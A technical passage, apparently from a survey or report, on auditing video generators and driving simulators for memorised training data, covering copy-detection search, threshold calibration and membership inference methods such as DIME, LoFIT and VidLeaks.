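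When the researchers gave images the wrong captions, most of the gaps were negative, meaning the model showed weaker memorization of those images than with no caption. A tester checking whether a simulator has stored a certain flood clip should therefore use the same prompt that produced the suspicious scene. For a driving simulator, the car's speed, the weather label and the boxes around other vehicles probably matter too, since the model receives all of them during training. A very detailed prompt could match only one training clip.

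López Amado and colleagues did not test whether the right caption can make a model reproduce an outlier that random sampling never produces. Their models with planted outliers didn't use captions, and the Stable Diffusion images were already known to be reproduced by the model. Their theory suggests that a caption could have this effect, and testers have good reason to assume that it can for rare scenes until someone tests it.

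### How models generate scenes they never saw

A model can also draw on a stored record to generate a new scene without copying the whole record. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied how a model can combine rare features that appear only separately in its training data.

The theory covers linear models, which add up a value for each feature. Suppose such a model has learned from many examples that a motorway adds 2 to the total. One example contains a motorway and a sofa and has a total of 7, so the sofa must add 5. Another contains a motorway and a flood and has a total of 5, so the flood must add 3. The model can correctly predict 10 for a motorway with a sofa and a flood, even though no example contained both. This works because each example has only one rare feature. If the only sofa and the only flood had appeared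 in the same example, the model could not have separated their contributions.

Zhou and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict the sum of the values of three pictures, mostly handwritten digits. Ten pictures of unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9, appeared only once in training. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training.

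A network that processed each picture separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it could memorize its training data. A strong penalty on large weights, which made memorization harder, raised the loss to 2.87. Memorizing the rare characters helped the network use them in new combinations. A network that mixed the three pictures from the start had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so the network's design mattered even more.

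The test used the same pictures of rare characters as the training data, which made it easier, and the networks predicted numbers rather than video. Still, the result suggests that a recombined scene can depend heavily on memorized records. If a simulator puts a sofa that appeared in only one training clip into a flood that appeared in only one other, removing either clip from the training data might spoil the scene, even though neither clip looks much like the whole.

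Video generators can also combine things they have learned. Kang and colleagues showed this in the same experiments with simulated objects in which models imitated the closest training example. Each video contained four of eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing. Human reviewers judged 67% of the model's videos of these ten physically abnormal when it had trained on six of the other combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on all 60. The larger training sets also contained more videos, but Kang and colleagues concluded that variety mattered more than volume.

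The same approach failed when a situation fell outside the range of the training data. For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had a velocity error of 0.012 within that range, close to the measurement error of 0.010, and 0.427 outside it. Neither 100 times as much data nor a larger model reliably reduced the error outside the range.

In some errors, the models imitated training examples. In one experiment, the training videos contained only fast balls, and the researchers mirrored some of the videos so that balls moved in both directions. When they showed the model a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn around and move left. A slow ball moving right is not far in velocity from a ball moving left, so the model may have treated a mirrored video as the closest match. A search for the source of such a scene might find a normal training video,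 because the error came from the model applying that video to the wrong situation.

The models handled gaps inside the training range better. Kang and colleagues left out some combinations of speeds for two colliding balls but trained on speeds all around them, and the models predicted the missing collisions well. How far a rare scene lies outside the training data therefore matters more than whether the data includes that exact scene.

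Those models were small by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters, and learned only from simple simulations. Newer work shows that larger, pretrained video models can learn to do more than copy the nearest example. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six such models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. Before this extra training, none could produce a normal swing.

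To test for copying, the researchers changed the shaking halfway through a video by halving it, stopping it or switching it to something else. The altered shaking matched no training record, so a model that replayed a training video would get the rest of the swing wrong. The model Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. Four others did so in between 53 and 63 cases, and the weakest did so in 27.

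Five of the six models also learned to reproduce the way a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, although the training objective included no physics. If a lamp takes 2 seconds per swing at an angle of 10 degrees, it takes about 2.14 seconds at 60 degrees. This effect hardly shows in the training videos, where the motion that reveals it made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

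This is consistent with the earlier finding about extrapolation. The altered earthquakes were new, but the models had seen thousands of videos of the same kind of lamp responding to similar shaking. A company with thousands of recordings of cars braking on wet roads might get similar results for a new braking maneuver, but it would have less reason to expect them for a kind of flood that appears once in its data.

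A model may also fail to generate a lamp's swing from one input even when it can do so from another. When Li and colleagues gave the models a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan made it swing with the right timing, and only in three of four runs. Another model, Hunyuan, left the lamp frozen in the air, but it continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of video of a real swing that ended in the same position. A tester who sees an impossible movement in a simulated scene could therefore rerun the scene with more recorded video at the start before concluding that the simulator never learned how such objects move.

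Li and colleagues also trained the models on a double pendulum and a rocking block that strikes the ground. The models reproduced sustained motion more faithfully than brief impacts. Collisions are brief impacts, so a driving simulator might get a crash wrong even if it simulates the moments before it correctly.

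## Can a search of the training data find the source?

If the tester has the training data, a search can find a training clip that looks like a generated scene. It works best on copies of whole images. In driving footage the street fills most of the picture, so a search tends to match the street even when the tester is asking about a crash.

Suppose a generative simulator produces a crossroads with a brick church on one corner. A white delivery van comes from the left, runs a stop sign and hits the side of the test car. An engineer wants to know whether this crash appeared in a training clip.

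### How the search works

Comparing clips pixel by pixel is hopeless, because a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. Search tools use a neural network to turn each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that copies of the same image get similar vectors. The search then has four steps:

1. Take frames from every training clip and turn each one into a vector.
2. Store the vectors in an index, which makes nearby vectors quick to find.
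3. Turn the frames of the generated scene into vectors and look up their nearest neighbors.
4. Discard neighbors below a similarity threshold and inspect the rest.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

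Most studies of copying in image generators use SSCD, a network that Pizzi, Roy and colleagues built at Meta for content moderation and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). The network turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers. They trained it to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, made by blurring it, cropping it or pasting text over it. They also trained it to push each vector away from its nearest unrelated neighbor, which makes a single similarity threshold work better across different kinds of image.

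Some images resemble many others, so Pizzi and colleagues also tested a correction that subtracts an image's average similarity to its closest matches in a separate background collection. Suppose an empty motorway scores 0.6 against a training frame and 0.55 against background footage, while the church scores 0.6 and 0.2. With full subtraction, the motorway's score falls to 0.05 and the church's to 0.4.

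Pizzi and colleagues list two weaknesses of SSCD that matter a great deal for driving. It may treat different photos of the same landmark as copies, so any drive past the church could look like a copy. It also often misses a copied object that fills only a small part of a larger picture, so a van copied from another clip could go unnoticed.

### What a search costs

Lookups are fast once the index exists. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) describes a detector for faces and medical images that compares an image with 122,825 training images in 1.3 milliseconds. NVIDIA's 21,000 hours of driving footage, sampled once a second from one camera, would give about 76 million frames. At four bytes per number, their SSCD vectors would take up about 155 gigabytes. Even if lookup time grew in proportion to the number of images, checking each generated frame would take less than a second.

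Building the index is the slow part because the network has to process every frame, but the company does this only once for each version of the training data. Chen and colleagues, who defined content and motion memorization separately, call searching whole training sets computationally infeasible for large models. But they wanted to catch copies while a user waits for a video, and an engineer checking a few dozen suspicious failures can wait longer.

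The company can only index footage it holds, which may not include the base model's training data.

The search also becomes less accurate as the archive grows. When Dombrowski and colleagues tested SSCD on pairs of images, it separated badly degraded copies from unrelated images with an AUC of 0.996. When they scored each image by its best match in a whole training set, the AUC fell to 0.812. Among many thousands of unrelated images, a few will look similar by chance, so a threshold that works for a small archive will flag too many images in a large one.

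### Measuring content and motion in video

*Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) introduced the first video version of SSCD. This version joins the vectors of all the frames in a video into one long vector, then compares the generated video's vector with the training clip's. If the generated video starts a second later than the training clip, each frame is compared with the wrong frame.

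Chen and colleagues compare every generated frame with every training frame and keep the highest similarity. To test this, they generated 1,000 videos with ModelScope, an open text-to-video model, and asked people to label which ones copied training videos. Their content score had an AUC of 0.995 against those labels, compared with 0.974 for the older method. Because one matching frame is enough, the whole scene would count as a match even if the only matching frame showed the crossroads before the van appears.

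The motion score uses optical flow, which estimates how far and in what direction each pixel moves between two frames. It takes the cosine similarity of the two videos' flow at each pixel, averages it over the picture and then over three consecutive steps, and keeps the value for the best-matching stretch. The score had an AUC of 0.974 against human labels, but only 0.758 without the filter that removes still frames and panning cameras.

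Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the motion score compares direction but not speed. A van crossing at 20 kilometers per hour could match one crossing at 60 perfectly, although the driving software might have time to brake only for the slower one. *VidLeaks* (2026) argues more broadly that pixel-level motion is an unreliable sign of memorization, because video models learn the general texture of a movement and not its exact path.

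Chen and colleagues applied both scores to five open video generators. Four generate video from text and were trained at least partly on WebVid-10M, a public collection of captioned videos. The researchers prompted these four with 500 captions from the collection's most duplicated videos. They also tested ModelScope on prompts known to make image generators copy photos from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. The fifth generator, RaMViD, takes no prompt and was trained on UCF-101, a much smaller set of videos of human actions. A video counted as memorized if it scored above 0.4 for content or 0.5 for motion.

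| Model | Training data searched | Memorized content | Memorized motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| ModelScope | LAION photos | 15.4% | not measured |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.0% | 23.8% |

The researchers chose prompts likely to trigger copying, so the rates for the text-to-video models are far from typical. In the LAION result, a video generator reproduced photos used to train the image model it was built on. A simulator built on a general model could do the same, and a search of the driving footage alone would miss the source.

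*VMDT* (2025) found much less copying. Its video models' outputs had an average similarity of about 0.24 to WebVid-10M videos, compared with about 0.7 for image generators and their training data, and it reports no verbatim copies. But a low average can hide a minority of copies. In Chen and colleagues' test, ModelScope's average content score was 0.33, yet 18% of its videos passed the threshold. *VMDT* also reports pieces of WebVid's watermark in some VideoCrafter2 videos. A watermark covers little of the frame, so a model can copy it without raising the similarity of the whole picture much.

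### Where to set the threshold

Thresholds such as 0.4 and 0.5 are conventions. Whether a score is high depends on how similar real, unseen footage would be to the training data. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports that images from its generator had an average similarity of 0.850 to their nearest training images. Real photos that the model had never seen scored 0.890, so the 0.850 alone is not evidence of copying.

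Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested the usual 0.5 threshold on 61 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 was known to have memorized. The threshold flagged 39. They then ran a calibrated test that compared each image's typical similarity to its copies with the same measure for 300 ordinary training images. This test flagged 36 images, while limiting the expected share of false alarms among them to 5%. The two methods agreed on 30.

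The fixed threshold did reasonably well here, since only one of 2,365 images generated from ordinary captions passed it. But nobody could have known that without running the controls, and a threshold that works for web photos may fail for road scenes.

The choice of controls also matters, because a generated image can be closer to its suspected source than to random training images without being memorized. When Majhi and Bagchi used random training images as controls for the 2,365 ordinary images, the test wrongly identified 596 as memorized. A caption describes its image, so anything generated from the caption resembles that image more than a random one. Similarly, a generated crossroads at dusk will look more like a training clip of a crossroads at dusk than like a random clip, whether or not the simulator copied it.

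Driving footage needs especially strict controls because cars pass through the same places repeatedly. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that training and test locations overlap substantially in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, two popular benchmarks for driving software. The best controls for the church scene would be recordings that show the same crossroads but that the company kept out of training.

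### When the street matches but the collision does not

Suppose the engineer's search returns a training clip of the crossroads with a content score of 0.62. The clip has the same church, parked cars and road markings, but no van. The usual thresholds would still class the scene as memorized.

The engineer then searches with 20 recordings of the crossroads that the simulator never trained on. Their best matches score between 0.58 and 0.71, so a score of 0.62 is normal for a new drive through the crossroads. The engineer can conclude from the search that the training data includes this street, but not that the simulator copied this clip.

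The motion score is misleading as well. Say the road and buildings fill 90% of the picture and stream past in nearly the same way in both videos, with a similarity of 0.95. The van fills the other 10%. It moves to the right, while the background in that part of the training clip slides to the left, so the similarity there is −1. The average is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.755

That is well above the 0.5 threshold, but the only movement that matters for the test is the opposite of what the training clip contains. Once the engineer subtracts the test car's own motion, almost nothing moves in the training clip and the match disappears.

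Next, the engineer cuts the van out of each generated frame and searches for it in an index of vehicles cut out of the training clips. Many white vans look similar, but none of them runs a stop sign or hits anything. The street therefore has a likely source in the training data, but the collision has no known source. The engineer should record these as two findings, because a single label, "memorized" or "invented", would be wrong about either the collision or the street.

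An experiment with driving software suggests that the street match matters less in a test like this one. Löwens and colleagues replaced a driving model's camera images with stored vectors from up to ten earlier drives within 20 meters. The vectors contained information about the street but not about current traffic. The model scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. In RealEngine, a simulator whose safety tests add other road users to the scene, it scored 28.1, against 53.8 with cameras. Information about the street was nearly enough for ordinary driving but not for reacting to the added road users.

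The unmatched collision may still come from the base model's training data, or from a crash in the driving footage that looks nothing like it.

### Searching descriptions instead of pictures

Even if the archive contains a similar crash, in which a red pickup runs a stop sign at night in another city, a search for similar pictures would probably miss it. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same weakness when they used SSCD to match different images of the same person or patient. SSCD found only 2.8% of the pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of new images. A version of their own detector, trained on labels saying which images belonged together, found 49.6%. Training a similar detector for crashes would require thousands of labeled examples of the same kind of event filmed in different places.

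Written descriptions offer a cheaper way to ignore appearance. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, divide a driving scene into five layers:

- the road
- the structures around it
- temporary changes, such as roadworks
- moving objects
- conditions such as weather and light

A language model fills in each layer from a video, and another model turns each layer's text into a vector. A layer's originality score is its highest cosine similarity to the same layer in any real scene, so a high score means low originality. An earlier method by Aasi and colleagues used the least similar real scene, so it could not show whether the generated scene was already in the real data.

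The moving-objects layer for the church scene might read "a vehicle from the left fails to stop and hits the side of the car". The red pickup's layer would be almost the same, even though its road, surroundings and light are different. Comparing the layers separately keeps those differences from hiding the match.

Hubert and colleagues tested the score on ten 20-second scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They had a language model turn each scene into rare scenarios by editing one layer at a time, which gave 500 new descriptions per experiment. In the first experiment, whole descriptions had an average similarity of 0.97 or 0.98 to the closest real scene, while the edited layers scored between 0.83 and 0.91. The unchanged layers raised the whole-description scores and so hid most of the edit.

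The researchers wanted to measure how new their scenarios were and planted no known copies, so nobody knows how often the score would find a real source. The scores also fall in a narrow range, with no two descriptions in any experiment scoring below 0.7 for similarity. A tester would need controls here as well.

A second version of the score counts the objects of each type. A scene with two vehicles, a pedestrian and an inanimate object becomes (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), where the zeros stand for cyclists, animals and everything else. The counts are easy to check but leave out what happens. A van that hits a cyclist and a van that waits for one both become (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so their similarity is 1. The counts also depend on how the language model writes. It often grouped several cars into one entry or dropped them, and the average number of moving objects per scene fell from 6.4 in the real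 descriptions to 2.7 in the generated ones.

Hubert and colleagues leave the timing of events to future work, but timing can decide the outcome of a braking test. Two descriptions of a van running a stop sign could match even if one van appears three seconds before the collision and the other appears half a second before it. The search gives the engineer a list of clips to watch, but a match is weak evidence of copying because a large archive may contain hundreds of vehicles that run stop signs.

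The description should be based on the finished video, not the prompt, because the two can differ. In one of Hubert and colleagues' examples, the prompt specified a truck in front of the car. The video generator had started from a real image without a truck, so it generated one overtaking from the left.

### Influence without a copy

Even a perfect search for copies would miss some of the training data's influence. Kaiser and Kollmann's work on structural memorization, the different treatment of training and unseen images, includes a test of what happens while a model generates an image. They stopped image generators partway through and had them predict the finished picture. They then compared each prediction with its 20 nearest training images and its 20 nearest unseen images of the same class:

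training affinity = average similarity to training images − average similarity to unseen images

If the averages are 0.64 and 0.61, the affinity is 0.03. Kaiser and Kollmann found that the predictions were more similar to the training images than to unseen images, and that this difference grew as training continued and in larger models. The predictions' similarity to unseen images did not fall, so the models were still getting better at producing realistic pictures.

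Majhi and Bagchi found a similar bias toward the training data in finished images. They tested 24 small image generators that copied almost nothing, and checked whether each one's images were closer to its training data than to unseen images more often than chance would explain. Seven generators showed this pattern, but none did when the test counted only near-duplicates. A search for copies would therefore have missed the training images' clear effect on what those seven produced.

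When Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model with its images divided into more and more classes, the gap between its accuracy on training and unseen images grew. This gap may therefore be larger in driving simulators, whose detailed inputs can match only a few training clips. But all these experiments used small photos, and nobody has measured the gap in a driving simulator.

This means the simulator could have been biased toward a few dozen near misses in its training data when it generated the van collision, without copying any of them. Training affinity would not identify those clips, because it is an average over many images. Kaiser and Kollmann also do not establish how such a bias during generation relates to copying in the finished image.

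## How well does membership inference work on diffusion, video and world models?

Membership inference works well on records that a model trained on many times and poorly on records it trained on only once. This makes it less useful to testers, who need it most for closed pretraining data, which a large model may train on only once. Some of the highest published scores may come from differences between the members and non-members that researchers chose to compare.

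The engineer found no source for the van collision in the driving footage. Suppose they then find a dashcam clip on the web of a white van running a stop sign and hitting a car. The base model's training data is closed, so they can't search it for the clip. Instead, they test whether the model responds to the clip as it does to clips it was trained on.

### From reconstruction error to a calibrated score

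The basic test measures how well the model removes noise from the clip:

1. Add a known amount of random noise to the clip.
2. Have the model predict the noise.
3. Measure the difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, average the errors, and flag the clip as a member if the average is below a threshold.

Training reduces this error on members, so members should have lower errors than clips the model never saw. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the error is a strong sign of membership at roughly the lower two thirds of noise levels. At higher noise levels, too little of the clip remains for the error to differ much between members and other clips.

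The raw error also depends on how hard the clip is to denoise. An empty motorway in fog might have an error of 0.05 even if it wasn't in the training set, while a collision with flying debris might have an error of 0.10 even if it was. A threshold of 0.07 would misclassify both. Calibration corrects for this by comparing each error with the error expected for an unseen clip of the same difficulty. If the expected error is 0.05 for the motorway and 0.16 for the collision, the ratios of actual to expected error are 1 and about 0.63, and only the collision looks like a member.

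One way to estimate the expected error is quantile regression, in which testers train a separate predictor on non-members to set a threshold for each image, such as the error that only 1% of similar non-members would fall below. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, notes that this avoids the need for shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target model that testers train on data they control. If a developer fine-tuned the target, meaning they trained an existing model further on a smaller dataset, testers can use the original model's error as the expected error because that model never saw the new data.

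Calibration works only if the non-members resemble the clip being tested. If the engineer calibrates with quiet suburban drives, the expected error will be too low for a collision clip.

### DIME's two signals

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, derived their test from the perfect denoiser, whose output is an average of the training records weighted toward those closest to the input. Let x be the record under test and Y a training record picked at random according to these weights. The average squared distance between them splits into two parts:

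average of |Y − x|² = |average of Y − x|² + spread of Y

The distance from x to the average is the reconstruction error that earlier attacks measure. The spread, which Do and Alabi call crowding, measures how far apart the averaged records are.

Crowding matters when a non-member sits in the middle of a cluster, because its reconstruction error can be low. Suppose the training data contains only the values −1 and 1, and the tester checks 0. The two records get equal weight, so their average is 0 and the reconstruction looks perfect. The spread, however, is 1, which shows that 0 is a non-member. An error-based test could likewise classify an unseen clip of an ordinary crossroads as a member, because the average of many similar clips may be close to it.

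Do and Alabi estimate crowding by giving the input a small random nudge and comparing the model's predictions before and after. If one record dominates the average, the denoiser returns nearly the same record after the nudge, but if several records share the weight, the average shifts. The method needs at least two passes through the network, one for the original input and one for the nudged input. More nudges give a steadier estimate.

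They compared DIME with four kinds of earlier attack on five image generators. The table shows true positive rates at 1% false positives.

| Images | Best earlier attack | DIME, 2 queries | DIME, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 17.0% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 19.0% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| STL10-U (small photos) | 80.9% | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 12.9% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
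| ImageNet (larger photos) | 9.3% | 14.3% | 15.3% |

On CIFAR-10, DIME identified three times as many members as the best earlier attack, although the AUC rose only from 0.920 to 0.939. Most of the improvement was in confident identifications.

However, the CIFAR-10 model was easy to attack. Do and Alabi reused a public model trained on 25,000 images, and *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) lists 4,096 passes over the data for a model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet test took its non-members from ImageNetV2, a separate collection, so part of the score may reflect differences between the collections.

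Do and Alabi also chose DIME's settings using images they knew to be members or non-members. An engineer testing a closed base model may not know for certain that any image is a member.

DIME should work best on rare clips, much as the critical scale worked best on unusual images. An isolated member's error and crowding should both be close to zero, while an isolated non-member should have a large error. But Do and Alabi report averages over whole test sets, so their results don't show whether DIME does work best on rare clips.

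A developer can also train a model in a way that defeats the test. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change a model, and it puts a ceiling on every membership test:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no test can identify more than about 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Do and Alabi trained face generators on 1,000 photos and found that differential privacy cut DIME's true positive rate from 22.4% to 1.2% or less. The engineer would learn almost nothing about the van clip from a negative result on such a model.

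### Testing with other captions

Generators that take text offer another way to test for membership. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, keep the noisy image the same and change only its caption. If a model trained on an image with its caption, they reasoned, other captions should do little to improve its prediction. Their score, called LoFIT, is

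v = (r · δ) / |δ|

Here r is the error in the predicted noise under the original caption, and δ is the change in the prediction under another caption. A negative v means that moving slightly toward the other caption's prediction would reduce the error.

For example, suppose each prediction has two numbers, with r = (2, 0) and δ = (−3, 4). The length of δ is 5, so v = −6/5 = −1.2, and the other caption would help a good deal. If r were (0.5, 0) with the same δ, v would be −0.3, which is more like a member's value. LoFIT averages v over several captions and noise levels.

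Cha and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 10,000 captioned Flickr photos for about 32 passes. LoFIT separated these photos from others in the same collection with an AUC of 0.935 and identified 45.4% of the training photos at a 1% false positive rate. The raw error had an AUC of 0.524 and identified 1.3%, barely better than chance. A version of LoFIT with fewer captions identified 35.3% at this stage and 87.5% after twice as much fine-tuning.

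Repetition and the choice of test therefore matter a great deal. A tester who used only the raw error would have concluded that the model showed no sign of its training data, while LoFIT could identify nearly half of that data with few false alarms.

Cha and colleagues also tested LoFIT on two open video generators that they fine-tuned on the datasets Anime-Shooter (animation) and OpenVid (general video).

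| Video model and fine-tuning data | AUC, raw error | AUC, LoFIT | LoFIT's true positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2b, Anime-Shooter | 0.580 | 0.948 | 69.2% |
| CogVideoX-2b, OpenVid | 0.504 | 0.656 | 11.6% |
| Wan2.1, Anime-Shooter | 0.515 | 0.610 | 11.2% |
| Wan2.1, OpenVid | 0.502 | 0.604 | 10.5% |

Guessing would catch 5% of members at this threshold, so LoFIT did only about twice as well as chance in three of the four cases. These tests are relevant to driving because NVIDIA's simulator is also a fine-tuned video model. But a simulator's developer can normally search the fine-tuning footage directly, so LoFIT would be more useful here to an outside tester, such as a regulator.

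LoFIT also works best with the exact caption from training. When Cha and colleagues replaced the Flickr captions with machine-written ones, the best AUC using text alone fell from 0.935 to 0.684. Randomly changing the model's internal representation of the caption raised it to 0.842, but that requires deeper access to the model. The engineer's web clip comes without the training caption or the other inputs that a driving simulator may have received with it.

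Both DIME and LoFIT query the denoiser with noisy inputs that the tester chooses, which a service that only returns finished videos doesn't allow. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, found a way to test fine-tuned image generators through their finished images. Stable Diffusion's noisiest training inputs still contain the original image at about 7% of its strength, and a model can learn to use this faint trace. The attack has three steps:

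1. Run the suspect image backward through the public, pretrained version of the model to get starting noise that carries a trace of the image.
2. Give this noise and the caption to the fine-tuned model, and let it generate an image.
3. Flag the suspect image as a member if the result is close to it.

Lian and colleagues report an AUC of 0.905 and a true positive rate of 21.8% at a 1% false positive rate for an attack that needs a service that accepts custom starting noise. The attack may work less well on simulators like GAIA-2, whose noisiest training inputs are pure noise, so they contain no trace of the clip for the model to learn from.

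### When members and non-members come from one source

Researchers test an attack by checking how well it separates known members from known non-members. If the two groups also differ systematically in some other way, such as source or style, the attack can succeed by detecting that difference rather than membership. This kind of difference is called distribution shift.

Liang and You built a benchmark, CopyMark, to measure how much of the reported success came from distribution shift and repeated training. The first two of its five setups copy earlier studies. The other three use models trained for only one pass over their data, with non-members as similar to the members as possible.

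They first checked whether the images alone were enough to tell members from non-members. They used CLIP to turn each image into a vector, compressed the vectors to three dimensions and looked for a flat plane that separated the two groups. In the setups copied from earlier studies, the plane put between 82% and 96% of each group on the correct side. In the three new setups, it put only 50% to 61% on the correct side when tested on fresh images.

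Next, they ran three attacks based on the model's error. They also trained an image classifier, which they call the blind baseline, to tell the two groups apart. It never queries the generator, so any success it has must come from differences between the two groups of images.

| Generator | Members / non-members | AUC of error-based attacks | Blind baseline: members / non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
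| Latent Diffusion | CelebA faces / FFHQ faces | 0.61–0.92 | 99.3% / 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION / MS-COCO photos | 0.59–0.76 | 90.0% / 11.6% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION / LAION | 0.51–0.54 | 45.9% / 39.4% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / MS-COCO photos | 0.50–0.52 | 88.0% / 15.6% |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru comics / HakuBooru comics | 0.50–0.51 | 42.0% / 30.6% |

The two Stable Diffusion rows use the same generator but take their non-members from different sources. The attacks caught between 21% and 31% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the non-members were MS-COCO photos, but less than 2% when they came from LAION. Most of the apparent success came from the difference between MS-COCO and LAION images.

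The CommonCanvas row shows how a check for distribution shift can fail. The plane hardly separated members from non-members, so Liang and You considered the shift minor. But the blind baseline, which could use anything in the pictures, flagged 88% of members and only 15.6% of non-members. Embeddings such as CLIP's mostly capture what a picture shows, and may miss differences in compression or camera quality.

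Error-based attacks fail on these models partly because one pass over the data barely lowers the error on any single image. The error also varies with the random noise the tester adds. Liang and You suggest this variation can be larger than the difference in error between members and non-members.

Attacks that use the model's gradients kept some of their accuracy. Gradients measure how each parameter would change if the model trained on an image, so the tester needs the whole model. When members and non-members both came from LAION, the better of two such attacks flagged 70.2% of members and 27.0% of non-members, clearly more accurate than the blind baseline. But Liang and You had used other images to set the threshold for 1% false positives, so a tester relying on that threshold would have expected far fewer false alarms. On the HakuBooru comics, which they split at random, the same attack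 flagged 56.7% of members and 41.9% of non-members, little better than the blind baseline.

*Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same problem. Filtering the images improved several attacks, but it had little effect on pretrained Stable Diffusion because the attacks failed completely on that model without the filter.

### What later attacks recovered

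In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should change the caption instead of the image. The generator's compressor smooths away small changes to an image, and the noise then hides what is left. Text goes into the model without noise. If the model trained on an image, slightly different captions should still produce something close to it, while the results for an unseen image should vary more.

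Their attack has a language model rewrite the caption in three ways, changing a few words, the style or part of the content. The attack then generates an image from each version and keeps the images most similar to the suspect image. It needs only a text-to-image service, so the engineer could try something similar on a closed model.

Cha and colleagues compared Qi and colleagues' attack with LoFIT on pretrained Stable Diffusion v1.5. The AUC was 0.571 for Qi and colleagues' attack, 0.602 for LoFIT and 0.527 for the raw error. At a 5% false positive rate, the two newer attacks caught 11.2% and 10.1% of members. Later work has therefore found a real but small membership signal in pretraining data.

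Even that signal initially came partly from distribution shift. Members' captions fitted their images better on average than non-members' captions did, and this fit alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.668. When Cha and colleagues kept only non-members with a similar fit, that AUC fell to 0.503, and the AUC of Qi and colleagues' attack fell from 0.611 to 0.571.

They then used the same attack to compare the non-members they had kept with those they had thrown out. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.635, even though the model had trained on neither group. That is higher than any score in the matched comparison of real members and non-members.

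### VidLeaks on three video generators

*VidLeaks* tests membership in text-to-video models using only the videos they generate. A separate model, Gemini Pro, captions the suspect video, and the tester uses that caption to generate several new videos with the model being tested. Two signals suggest whether the suspect video was in the training data.

The first signal is how closely the generated frames match the suspect video's keyframes, which are frames picked to represent the whole video. *VidLeaks* averages each generated frame's few highest similarities to the keyframes, then averages the results over all generated frames. It uses only the highest similarities because a model may have memorized only some moments of a video. If a frame's similarities to five keyframes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the top three average 0.8, while all five average 0.58.

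The other signal is how much the new videos vary. The test generates up to five videos from the same caption and, for each frame, averages its similarity to the previous frame and to the first frame. It then measures how much this average varies between the videos at each point in time. Low variation suggests that the video being tested was in the training data, because a model that learned how a scene develops should repeat it more consistently.

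The test covered three open models. AnimateDiff adds motion to an image generator, Mira learned from video throughout, and InstructVideo is a video model fine-tuned to match human preferences. *VidLeaks* combined the two signals under three levels of knowledge:

- **Labeled examples**: the tester has known members and non-members, and trains a classifier on them.
- **Non-members only**: the tester uses known non-members to work out which scores are normal.
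- **Queries only**: the tester has just the suspect video and the generator.

The table gives the AUC, followed by the true positive rate at 1% false positives.

| Model | Labeled examples | Non-members only | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 93.46% / 49.58% | 88.68% / 27.73% | 82.92% / 12.60% |
| Mira | 87.45% / 12.00% | 85.34% / 9.00% | 77.66% / 5.10% |
| InstructVideo | 98.04% / 45.00% | 98.17% / 59.26% | 97.01% / 62.28% |

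Matching keyframes did most of the work. With queries alone, it had an AUC of 96.54% on InstructVideo, and variation between videos had 79.32%.

The true positive rates are reported more precisely than the small test sets justify. Each model had about 500 members and 500 non-members, and in the setting with labeled examples, the classifier was tested on only a fifth of these videos, including about 100 non-members. A 1% false positive rate then allows only one false alarm, so one unusual video can move the threshold a lot. This may be why InstructVideo's true positive rate is lower with labeled examples than with queries alone, although labeled examples should help.

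### Could the source of the videos explain these scores?

*VidLeaks* took its members from WebVid-10M for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo, and from MiraData for Mira. It took all its non-members from a different dataset, Panda-70M. This kind of comparison gave misleading results in earlier studies of image generators.

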